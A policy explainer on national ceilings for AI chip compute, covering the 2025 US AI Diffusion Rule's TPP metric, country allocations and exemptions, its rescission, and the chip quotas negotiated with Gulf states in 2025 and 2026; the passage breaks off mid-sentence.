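# Setting, counting and verifying national limits on AI computing power

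## What a national compute ceiling is

A national compute ceiling is a numerical limit on how much computing power for artificial intelligence, or compute, a country may hold or import. In practice the limit applies to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, such as those designed by the American firm Nvidia. The United States wrote ceilings for most of the world's countries into its export regulations in January 2025 and abandoned them within months. It has since turned to quotas negotiated with individual governments, and to ratios and thresholds for data centres. Governments have previously set numerical limits on warships, exported computers, nuclear weapons, tanks and uranium centrifuges. Those limits raised the same practical problems as compute ceilings do, including how to add up items that differ, whose items to count, how to check the count, and what to do when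 the items improve.

### Why chips, and why cap a partner

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well, perhaps because its makers had learned from o1's outputs. Chips can't be copied that way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large clusters of chips are conspicuous, that outsiders can measure their capacity, and that very few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Governments and companies had already started using compute to govern AI when Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) wrote about doing so.

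Detection is less certain than this suggests. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, raises the possibility that China could hide a big cluster's electricity use inside that of an aluminium smelter. Companies can also use chips they don't hold by renting computing over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, cited credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. A limit on the chips inside a country's borders therefore doesn't cover all the compute its companies can use.

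American officials and analysts have given several reasons for capping the computing power of friendly countries. One is diversion, the movement of chips, or of access to them, to a place or user without authorisation. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* presents the country caps as an admission that the United States could not police every point in the trade and would instead shrink the surplus abroad that might reach China. This approach takes less policing, but it restricts every buyer in a capped country, including those who would not divert chips.

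Another reason is to keep the training of the most capable models at home. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet released with the January rule, states this aim directly. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials describe the risk from the most advanced models and the largest clusters spreading unchecked.

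A compute ceiling can also give the country that sets it bargaining power. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as a way to turn chip exports into leverage for geopolitical and technological concessions. For example, a government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's could double its cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* finds the same tactic aimed at companies. BIS first required a licence everywhere, then offered exemptions to data-centre firms that agreed to track and report their chips. Using this leverage can weaken it, though. CNAS warns that partners who grow uneasy about depending on American technology may look for compute elsewhere.

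### A unit for unlike chips

Counting chips one for one is the simplest method and a poor one. CSIS did so in estimating that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and then had to add that the real gap was larger because the American chips were faster. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

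TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The 2 is there because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the length of the numbers going into the multiplication, or of the longer one if they differ. Data sheets normally include the 2 already, so the formula comes down to trillions of operations per second times bits. In the agency's own example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Without the weighting, a chip would look twice as fast merely for handling numbers half as long.

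If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS ignores gains from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the speeds that Nvidia advertises. Without it, Nvidia's figures for 16-bit numbers are 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 (announced in 2020), 989 trillion for the H100 (2022) and 2,500 trillion for the Blackwell chip in its GB200 systems (2024). The last column of the table shows how many of each chip would add up to 790 million TPP, the allocation that BIS gave each capped country in 2025.

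| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips in 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | about 158,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1 | about 50,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2.5 | about 20,000 |

The White House described this allocation as the equivalent of 50,000 "advanced GPUs". That works out at 15,800 TPP each, so it must have meant the H100. A government that took this to mean 50,000 of any advanced GPU and ordered Blackwell chips would have reached the limit at about 20,000.

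Speeds quoted without a number format can mislead. CSIS gives the H100's speed as 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations a second, which is four times the figure in the table. That fits 8-bit numbers with sparsity included, though CSIS specifies neither. At that speed, it calculates that the 2.21 million H100s of the leading American labs supply 8,840 exaflops (an exaflop is a million trillion operations a second), about thirty times China's target of 300 for its national computing network. The same chips supply about 2,200 exaflops in dense 16-bit operations. If China's target is also in dense 16-bit operations, the ratio is about seven.

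TPP also determines which chips count. Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, which the A100 only just reaches, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by silicon area) is high enough. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Only chips in this top class counted towards the 2025 allocations, so a country could in principle own any number of other chips without using up its allocation.

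TPP measures arithmetic performance, which is often not the bottleneck. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can multiply them, and when a model is producing text, the chip may spend much of its time waiting for that data. The TPP formula leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip fetches data. It also leaves out the links between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, yet ten thousand chips have the same total TPP whether they share a fast network or sit in scattered offices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists operations per second, memory and the connection of devices as separate things to measure. BIS evidently saw the problem, because for certain exports in its 2025 rule it asked for the memory bandwidth of the chips and the total TPP of any cluster they would join.

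BIS counts the peak speed that the manufacturer claims, but real programs reach only a fraction of it, which depends on the software and the engineers' skill. Taking the best score over all bit lengths adds another distortion, because a chip that scores highest on very short numbers keeps that score even if its owner trains models in 16 bits.

The case for such a crude measure is that anyone with a data sheet can calculate it. Measured performance would vary with the test, and the parties could argue about the test for years. Like some cruder counting rules that arms-control negotiators have accepted, TPP is an agreed convention for how much each item adds to a total, whatever the item's actual content.

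### What the number applies to

The unit of a limit does not determine what the limit covers. The US rule of January 2025 is a useful example because it contained nearly every type of limit. Its text is preserved in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

An installed-base limit covers what a country or firm holds at a given time, and a flow limit covers what it may receive in a given period. BIS set a flow limit when it exempted small orders from licensing up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could take the full amount every year and own about 5,100 after three years. BIS called the country allocation an installed base, but planned to count only the licences it granted from the start of 2025. This left out every chip that had arrived earlier, so a country with a large stock from 2024 had the same room under its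 cap as a country with none. A true installed-base limit takes more work to enforce, because someone has to count the existing chips and subtract those that have failed or left.

A limit can apply to a country, a firm or a site, and limits at these levels can differ. Under the 2025 rule, a firm could apply to become a validated end user, a buyer with advance approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS explained that these firms' chips would not count towards the country's total, so the national ceiling did not limit all the computing power in the country. By 2027, a single validated firm could have held 5,064 million TPP in a country whose own allocation was 790 million.

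CSIS goes further and argues that the thing to watch is whether one laboratory can gather enough chips to train a leading model, rather than the national total. In its view, China could probably match the 100,000-chip cluster that the American company xAI had built in Memphis, despite holding a third as many chips as the United States. If that is right, a national limit of 50,000 H100s would keep a country below such a cluster, but a limit of a million would be little guide to whether a laboratory there could build one. A limit per site looks like the better tool for this purpose, though CSIS also notes a weakness in it, which is that Chinese developers are reportedly training models across several data centres at once.

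BIS set the country allocation as an absolute number but used ratios for validated firms based in the United States or its closest partners. Such a firm could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside that group of countries and no more than 7% in any single country there, and an American firm had to keep at least half in the United States. A firm with the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide could put 70,000 in one capped country, and a firm with two million could put 140,000. A limit set as a ratio thus rises automatically as the industry grows. But to apply the ratios, BIS needed a count of all the AI computing power a firm owned worldwide and an aggregation rule specifying which subsidiaries and parent companies to add together.

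A ceiling set as an absolute number can stay fixed or rise on a schedule. For validated firms that did not qualify for ratios, the limit in each country rose eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The country allocation stayed the same from 2025 to 2027.

A fixed ceiling gets tighter over time if a supplier wants to keep its lead, but looser if the supplier wants to keep a country from reaching a particular capability. The compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Three more years at that pace would be a 64-fold increase, and a country under a fixed cap would fall further and further behind. But CNAS reports that the compute needed to reach any given level of capability halves every eight months. Over the same three years, the country's unchanged stock of chips would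 become able to train models that had needed about 23 times as much compute at the start, so the country could eventually reach the capability the supplier feared without exceeding the cap. This supports Rhodium Group's complaint that the rule's caps and ratios risked becoming obsolete, though more for absolute caps than for ratios.

### Imposed limits and reciprocal limits

The United States wrote the 2025 ceilings alone. BIS was to review later allocations each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and the capped countries had no vote. They could get better terms by giving assurances, but the United States offered supply in return and did not limit its own chips. The US rules on exported computers worked the same way, and so do the recent chip quotas for Gulf states, although both sides negotiated those quotas.

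The treaties on warships, nuclear weapons and conventional forces were reciprocal, meaning each party accepted a limit because the others did. Iran's enrichment limits were only partly reciprocal, since Iran accepted them in exchange for sanctions relief and the other parties took on no matching limit. No reciprocal limit on compute exists yet, though in 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty for a global compute cap.

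A supplier has an easier job than treaty parties in some respects, because it can count chips from its own licence records and punish a breach by refusing the next shipment. However, its count leaves out chips from other suppliers, and refusing a shipment does nothing about chips already in place. Treaty parties want to limit everything the other side has, wherever it came from, so they need declarations (a party's own statement of what it holds and where) and some way to check them.

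Treaty parties also need each other's consent to change the rules. In 2023, after exporters complained that the existing text allowed several ways to calculate a chip's speed, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the measure with TPP on its own authority. Parties that found a similar flaw in their treaty's unit would have to negotiate a fix, and any party that benefited from the flaw would have reason to delay.

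## The US country allocations of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Since 2023 the United States had required licences for chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several other countries, and officials had negotiated large sales case by case. G42, an Emirati AI company, got Nvidia chips only after months of talks, during which it divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The Carnegie Endowment describes the rule as an attempt to replace such deals with a standard procedure for many countries.

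### Three groups of countries

BIS first required a licence to export any AI chip in its most tightly controlled class to any buyer in any country. It then relaxed the requirement to different degrees for different groups of countries.

Eighteen allies received the most favourable treatment. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company with its headquarters in one of them, or in the United States, could buy unlimited chips without a licence for use within the group, but it had to certify that it would not pass them to companies outside the group. BIS said it had chosen countries whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common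 security interests.

BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licences for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau. The remaining countries formed a middle group, the only group to get country allocations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a buyer's terms according to both the buyer's location and the headquarters of its ultimate parent company. A Singaporean firm's data centre in Germany didn't qualify for the allies' exemption, and a Chinese firm's subsidiary faced refusal wherever it was. The rule is less clear about allied firms buying chips for sites in middle-group countries. One clause presumed approval for any firm from an allied country, while the next presumed approval for shipments to a middle-group country only up to that country's allocation. A French firm ordering chips for a site in India fit both clauses.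 Under the guidance on the BIS website, its chips would have counted against India's allocation unless the firm had validated status.

The rule left some countries in the middle group better off. CSIS gives the example of parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where every purchase of controlled chips had required a licence and buyers could now get small quantities without one. Countries like Poland, which had faced no restriction, were worse off.

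### Counting towards the allocation

Each middle-group country was allocated 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 combined. BIS would normally approve licence applications for a country until the licensed total reached its allocation, then refuse them. A government could up to double its allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The regulations included a list for countries that had done so, which was empty when BIS published it. An exporter that wanted to exceed the allocation could start the process by giving Washington the names of officials to contact in the destination country.

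BIS planned to count the TPP on the licences it issued, which is much easier than counting chips in data centres. But a licence can go unused. A buyer could have applied for far more chips than it needed, or a reseller could have applied on speculation, and either would have used up the country's allocation with chips that never arrived. BIS therefore required a purchase order or equivalent firm contract with each application, and said it would generally license only the quantity ordered. It also cut the normal life of a licence from four years to one. These measures would have discouraged hoarding but not ended it, because a purchase order could be conditional on the licence, so a buyer risked little by signing one. The counting clause did not provide for returning the unused part of an expired licence to the country's allocation.

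BIS also described the counting period inconsistently. In the explanatory preamble, it wrote that it would total the licences issued "in a given calendar year", but under the regulation itself it would total them cumulatively from 2025. A count that restarted each January would have allowed a country 150,000 H100s over the three years instead of 50,000. The regulation is the binding text, and CSIS reads the allocation as a single total, so that a country that used it up in 2025 could import nothing more under it until after 2027.

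BIS promised to publish each country's running total on its website, and put up a page for it in January 2025. A public tally lets buyers see how much of the allocation remains before they sign contracts, and lets a government see how quickly its firms are using it. It could also have started a rush to apply, because BIS set no order of priority among buyers and reserved nothing for hospitals or universities, so the allocation would in effect have gone to whoever applied first.

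### What BIS left out of the count

Only chips that arrived under ordinary licences counted towards a country's allocation. The table sets this route beside the others.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | H100-equivalents | Counted towards the 790 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per owner per calendar year | about 1,700 | No |
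| Nationally validated firm | 633 million TPP per firm per country, rising to 5,064 million | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universally validated firm | 7% of the firm's computing power per country, 25% across the group | depends on the firm | No |
| Manufacturing and storage | None | not applicable | No |

The small-order exemption required the least paperwork and had the largest potential effect. The buyer certified that it had not reached its limit for the year, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Sales through distributors did not qualify. BIS justified the exemption by saying that these quantities were well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders, by number rather than by computing power, were small enough to qualify.

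BIS set no limit on how many owners in a country could use the exemption. If 100 of them bought the maximum in one year, they would receive

100 × 26.9 million = 2,690 million TPP

which is 3.4 times the country's allocation for all three years, or about 170,000 H100s. Thirty owners at the limit would exceed the allocation within a year. So would ten owners who bought the maximum in each of the three years.

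A hundred separate lots of 1,700 chips mattered little if the ceiling was meant to stop anyone in a middle-group country from assembling a frontier-scale cluster, but a great deal if it was meant to shrink the surplus from which smugglers could draw. BIS made all the subsidiaries of one ultimate parent share a single annual limit. But it relied mainly on buyers to certify their own ownership, and Carnegie Endowment reports that officials were already worried about Chinese institutions building data centres under shell companies. BIS also let an owner from an allied country count a purchase against the annual limit of the company that would operate the chips, so an American cloud provider with twenty local operators could apparently have used twenty limits.

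The manufacturing exemption covered chips that private companies held to develop, produce or store before sending them to customers. Without it, a country that assembled servers for export would have used up its allocation on machines that it didn't keep. The companies could not use these chips to train AI models, and each facility had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving it and update them at least every six months. Powerful chips designed and marketed for uses other than data centres, such as gaming, could also go to the middle group without a licence, so they would not have appeared in a tally of licences.

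Finally, BIS wrote that chips would stop counting once their owner had lost, broken, moved or resold them. This follows from the idea of an installed base, since a broken chip supplies no compute. It also avoided counting a chip twice if its resale within the country required another licence. But BIS could deduct a failed chip from a tally of licences only if somebody reported it. It required validated firms to report losses every six months, and described no similar report from ordinary licence holders. The deduction would also have made room for a replacement if a firm reported as lost a chip that someone had smuggled to China.

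### Ceilings for validated firms

BIS wanted large buyers to seek validated status, which came in two forms. Firms from anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply to be national validated end users, which needed a separate approval to receive chips in each country where they wanted to build. Only firms from the United States and the 18 allies could become universal validated end users, which needed a single approval covering most of the world.

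BIS set a quarterly schedule of limits for nationally validated firms. The limit per firm per country started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose by 316.5 million a quarter to 1,899 million in early 2026. It then rose by 791.25 million a quarter to 5,064 million at the start of 2027, where it stayed for the rest of the year. In H100s, the limit started at 40,000 and rose by 20,000 a quarter, then by 50,000 a quarter, to 320,000. The limit for one firm started below the allocation for a whole country, passed it in the second quarter of 2025, and was 6.4 times as large by 2027.

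These limits were cumulative, so a firm that held 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the next quarter. But each firm had its own limit, and BIS did not cap the number of validated firms in a country. Ten validated firms in India could have held 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2027, or 64 times India's allocation. The allocation would then have limited only the firms that had not qualified.

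BIS said that it based the schedule on the size of the clusters developers would need to train the largest models, and set it about 12 months, or one generation, behind. The limit for the end of 2025 allows a rough check of that lag. CSIS says xAI's Memphis cluster was the largest in the United States in 2024. If it held 100,000 chips, as CSIS reports in one paper, the schedule reached its size about a year later, as BIS intended. But in its analysis of the Diffusion Rule, CSIS says 100,000 H100s would be three times the cluster's capacity. By that figure, a validated firm in Malaysia could have passed the largest American cluster of 2024 in the first quarter of 2025.

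The schedule was also a three-year forecast, and such forecasts go wrong quickly in this field. Its limits rose eightfold in two years. At the six-month doubling time that the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives for training compute, the frontier would have risen sixteenfold. If clusters grew at that pace, a firm that started 12 months behind would have been 18 months behind by early 2027. The true gap is hard to estimate because clusters may grow more slowly than training compute, since developers can also train for longer. BIS accepted the risk of a wrong forecast to give companies a timetable they could plan around.

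Universally validated firms instead had ceilings set as shares of their computing power. A firm could place up to 25% in the middle group but no more than 7% in any one of those countries, so using the full 25% meant spreading it over at least four of them. Only American firms had to keep half of their computing power at home, so a Japanese firm could have placed all its chips in Norway, for example.

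To calculate the shares, BIS counted the chips that a firm and its affiliates owned, so chips that the firm rented fell under their owner's limits. This gave cloud companies and data-centre landlords some room to arrange whose limits applied, although BIS required both the owner and the operator of the chips to have validated status if these were different companies.

The White House expected the 7% share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips for a single firm. To place even 200,000 chips in one middle-group country, a firm would have needed about 2.9 million worldwide, so only the very largest companies could have built on that scale. The other two shares were close to existing practice. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the United States and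 allied countries combined. BIS was therefore mostly preserving the industry's existing distribution, though firms with unusual plans would have had to change them.

Validated status came with 19 requirements by CSIS's count, including staff vetting, security plans for shipments, and no dependence on Chinese AI chips. BIS also barred validated firms from using their chips outside the United States and allied countries to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without permission. It required a licence to export the weights (the learned parameters) of such models, unless the developer had published them. A validated firm in India could therefore own a very large number of chips but still need permission to train a frontier model on them.

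### The arguments over the rule

Opponents objected to giving the same allocation to very different countries. CSIS notes that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. The allocation also varied widely per person, since 50,000 H100s is about one for every 13 residents of Luxembourg but one for every 29,000 in India.

Defenders could answer that the country allocation was only a default. BIS presented it as a limit on buyers without validated status, and as a reason for them to seek that status. A single Indian company, once validated, could eventually build up more than six times India's allocation. Carnegie Endowment adds that most governments would hardly have noticed the limit, because few countries had the ambition or the means to build large AI data centres. This is a good reply about quantities, but a weaker one for a government that wanted to plan without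 asking Washington. Firms from the middle group normally needed an arrangement between their government and the United States before they could qualify, and then the approval of four American departments. CSIS also notes that many of these firms would have had to remove Chinese networking equipment they had bought because it was cheap.

Malaysia is the hardest case for the claim that few would notice the limits. Its data-centre capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the latest Nvidia chips. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the country allocation would have used about 70 megawatts, or 4% of that AI-ready capacity. Validated firms could have filled some of the rest, but Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to break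 the 7% limit. Much of Malaysia's loss would have been intended, since ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, and one of the Biden administration's aims was to cut off Chinese companies' access to computing abroad.

Allies in the middle group objected instead to being left out of the favoured one, which included only 13 of NATO's 32 members and 10 of the European Union's 27. Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were among those outside. A German company could not have moved a large number of H100s to its own data centre in Poland without a licence or validated status. CSIS's explanation is that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own, and that loyalty was not enough. That standard is defensible and fits the criteria BIS gave, but the rule did not assess each country against it, so a Polish official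 could not tell from the text what Poland would have to change to join the favoured group. The other reply was that American cloud companies could still build in Poland. Polish customers could have rented chips from them, but the American companies would have owned the chips.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". They objected to losing sales, but mostly argued that buyers in the middle group would turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Two days after the announcement, the host of a podcast by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summed up a related fear that the policy would speed up China's drive for self-reliance.

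Officials had considered this and answered that China had few chips to sell. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of their reasoning, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still importing and smuggling Western chips for its own use, so it would not export much. CSIS, though critical of the rule, agrees that Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term, because its chips were one or two generations behind. The defenders' argument was therefore the stronger one for 2025, but it would have weakened over the period of the allocations as Chinese production grew. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, submitted by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports chip controls, cites reports that TSMC had made enough silicon for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910C processors,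 despite sanctions.

CSIS worried more about countries drifting away gradually than about sudden defection. It thought that some middle-group countries might together build a modest AI industry outside American control. It also saw an incentive to publish model weights, because developers who trained a large model on American chips could escape the export control on its weights by doing so. China was already the most prolific contributor to open models, so the rule might have pushed countries towards the kind of AI development in which China was strongest.

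One of CSIS's complaints mixes two effects. CSIS calculates that the allocation of 50,000 H100s would have shrunk to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 13,200 of the newer GB300, and perhaps 6,400 chips of the 2027 generation. These quantities all have the same total TPP, so the falling chip count alone does not show a loss of computing power. But the way BIS scores chips would also have caused a real loss. CSIS's figure works out to about 60,000 TPP for each GB300, against 40,000 for the earlier Blackwell chip in the GB200. Nvidia achieved this gain by speeding up 4-bit arithmetic, and the two chips are about equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A country that used its whole allocation on GB300s would have had about 33 exaflops of 16-bit computing, compared with 49 from H100s.

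The rule also had supporters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. IAPS backed the aim of steering compute towards the United States and its partners but proposed basing ceilings on conduct, with strict import limits for countries, allies included, that failed to uphold American controls. Governments would therefore know how to avoid the limits.

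Lawyers objected, more practically, to the framework's complexity. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide for exporters, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), calls the controls arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued. The text supports this, since BIS in one place told validated data centres to report every 15 January and 15 July, and in another every 1 February and 1 August.

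### The decision not to enforce it

By early May, Carnegie Endowment (2025) was reporting that the new administration intended to repeal the rule and write a simpler one. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and that the department promised a formal notice and a replacement. BIS never enforced the country allocations, so there is no evidence on whether 790 million TPP would have held back Poland or India, or whether Malaysian buyers would have gone to Huawei.

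After BIS announced the rescission, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* warned exporters that the rule's provisions were still in the regulations because BIS had not yet published the formal notice. They remained there, unenforced, until BIS repealed the rule in November 2026. Governments that had planned around a ceiling now had to plan without knowing what would replace it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the reversals since then have left American partners unable to make short-term or medium-term plans with confidence.

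## Chip quotas negotiated with Gulf states, 2025 to 2026

On 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering letting the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of the most advanced AI chips a year until 2027 (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

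### The UAE framework of May 2025

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, as did a Reuters report published two days later in Malay Mail (2025), which gave the same quantities and added that the deal might run until 2030. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled an AI agreement in Abu Dhabi that same day, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned a quota, as Reuters noted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, carried by KSL.

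According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those on its own soil. Under this term, the UAE can have as much compute as it likes if it pays for as much in the United States. The White House did not specify whether "as powerful" referred to electricity or computing power.

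The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help to run. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated in The National (2025) that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Filling it at the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would take five years, so the quota fits the campus better if it lasts until about 2030 than if it ends in 2027.

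Bloomberg's sources put G42's share over the life of the deal at 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. That ratio makes sense only if it refers to the rule's limit for a single validated firm, which was to reach 320,000 H100s in 2027. G42's share would have been at least 20 times the country allocation of 50,000. G42 would receive 300,000 chips in three years, so each would have to be worth between 3.3 and 5 H100s, but the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems is worth 2.5. The sources were probably assuming faster chips in later years, or a deal that lasted beyond 2027. Nobody could settle the point, because the negotiators had left the definition of an advanced chip to a working group that did not yet exist.

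The first licences followed in the autumn. TechInformed, citing Bloomberg, put their value at several billion dollars. PC Gamer reported that the number of chips was secret and that none were specified for G42. In November, a Reuters story carried by KFGO valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion. At that price, licences worth $3 billion would cover roughly 105,000 chips, about a quarter of the yearly share reported for American firms.

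Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and that its new licences let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more as GB300s. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported the second figure as "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips". But a GB300 has about 12 times the TPP of an A100, so the licences probably covered about 5,000 chips, or about 7,500 if Microsoft was comparing speeds in 16-bit arithmetic.

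### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The US government published its first numbers on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, to each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) takes "equivalent" to mean equivalent computing power, so a company that chose a faster chip would get fewer of them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which treats the approvals as a precedent for later deals, omits the word and describes them as permission to buy up to 35,000 chips.

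The administration's first published approval for G42 covered 35,000 GB300s, or 2,100 million TPP at about 60,000 TPP each. This is 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had dropped as too restrictive, had allocated to the whole of the UAE for three years. It is only slightly more than the 1,899 million TPP that the rule would have let one validated firm hold there in early 2026.

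The approvals were also small beside the buyers' plans. G42's approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the press had reported for it. Humain had announced earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and its approval covered less than 6% of them. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that almost a year later Humain announced a programme to deploy about 27,000 chips, with the first phase starting in late 2026 and larger phases planned from mid-2027. If these chips are GB300s, the 2025 approval covers them, but most of the 600,000 would need new approvals.

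### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026, Commerce Department officials drafted a rule that would have extended this kind of bargaining to every country. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Citing a document they had seen, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March that the draft set stricter conditions for larger numbers of chips.

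Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, though it could be exempt if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that stopped them from linking to others in a cluster. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to Washington, as Saudi Arabia had already had to do. American export-control officials might also visit installations of up to 200,000 chips. For installations of 200,000 or more, officials were considering requiring the host country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

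The lowest step addressed a weakness in the Diffusion Rule, its exemption for small orders. Software that prevents clustering would make it less useful to collect chips through many small orders, provided that buyers could not remove it. The effect of the upper steps would have depended on which chips officials counted toward the same limit. Reuters describes some of these steps by installation and others by firm, and a firm could easily avoid a limit per installation by building a second one.

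The reported draft would have replaced national ceilings with a scale of conditions and ended the exemption that the Diffusion Rule gave close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the rule could help prevent chips from being diverted to China. But he called its licence requirements too broad and raised the concern that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department's statement gave some support to that concern. The department said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach used in the Gulf agreements, under which both countries had promised to invest in the United States.

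The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report. According to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the government's website recorded the withdrawal without giving a reason, and an official described all the discussions as preliminary.

### Licence-free access for the UAE

Four months later, BIS removed the limit on the UAE's most important buyers. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026 and moved the country into a more trusted group under the export regulations. Since 2025, BIS had enforced its worldwide licence requirement for top-class chips only in certain groups of countries, so this move alone would have freed every buyer in the UAE. BIS therefore kept the requirement there, and listed the buyers that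 were exempt from it:

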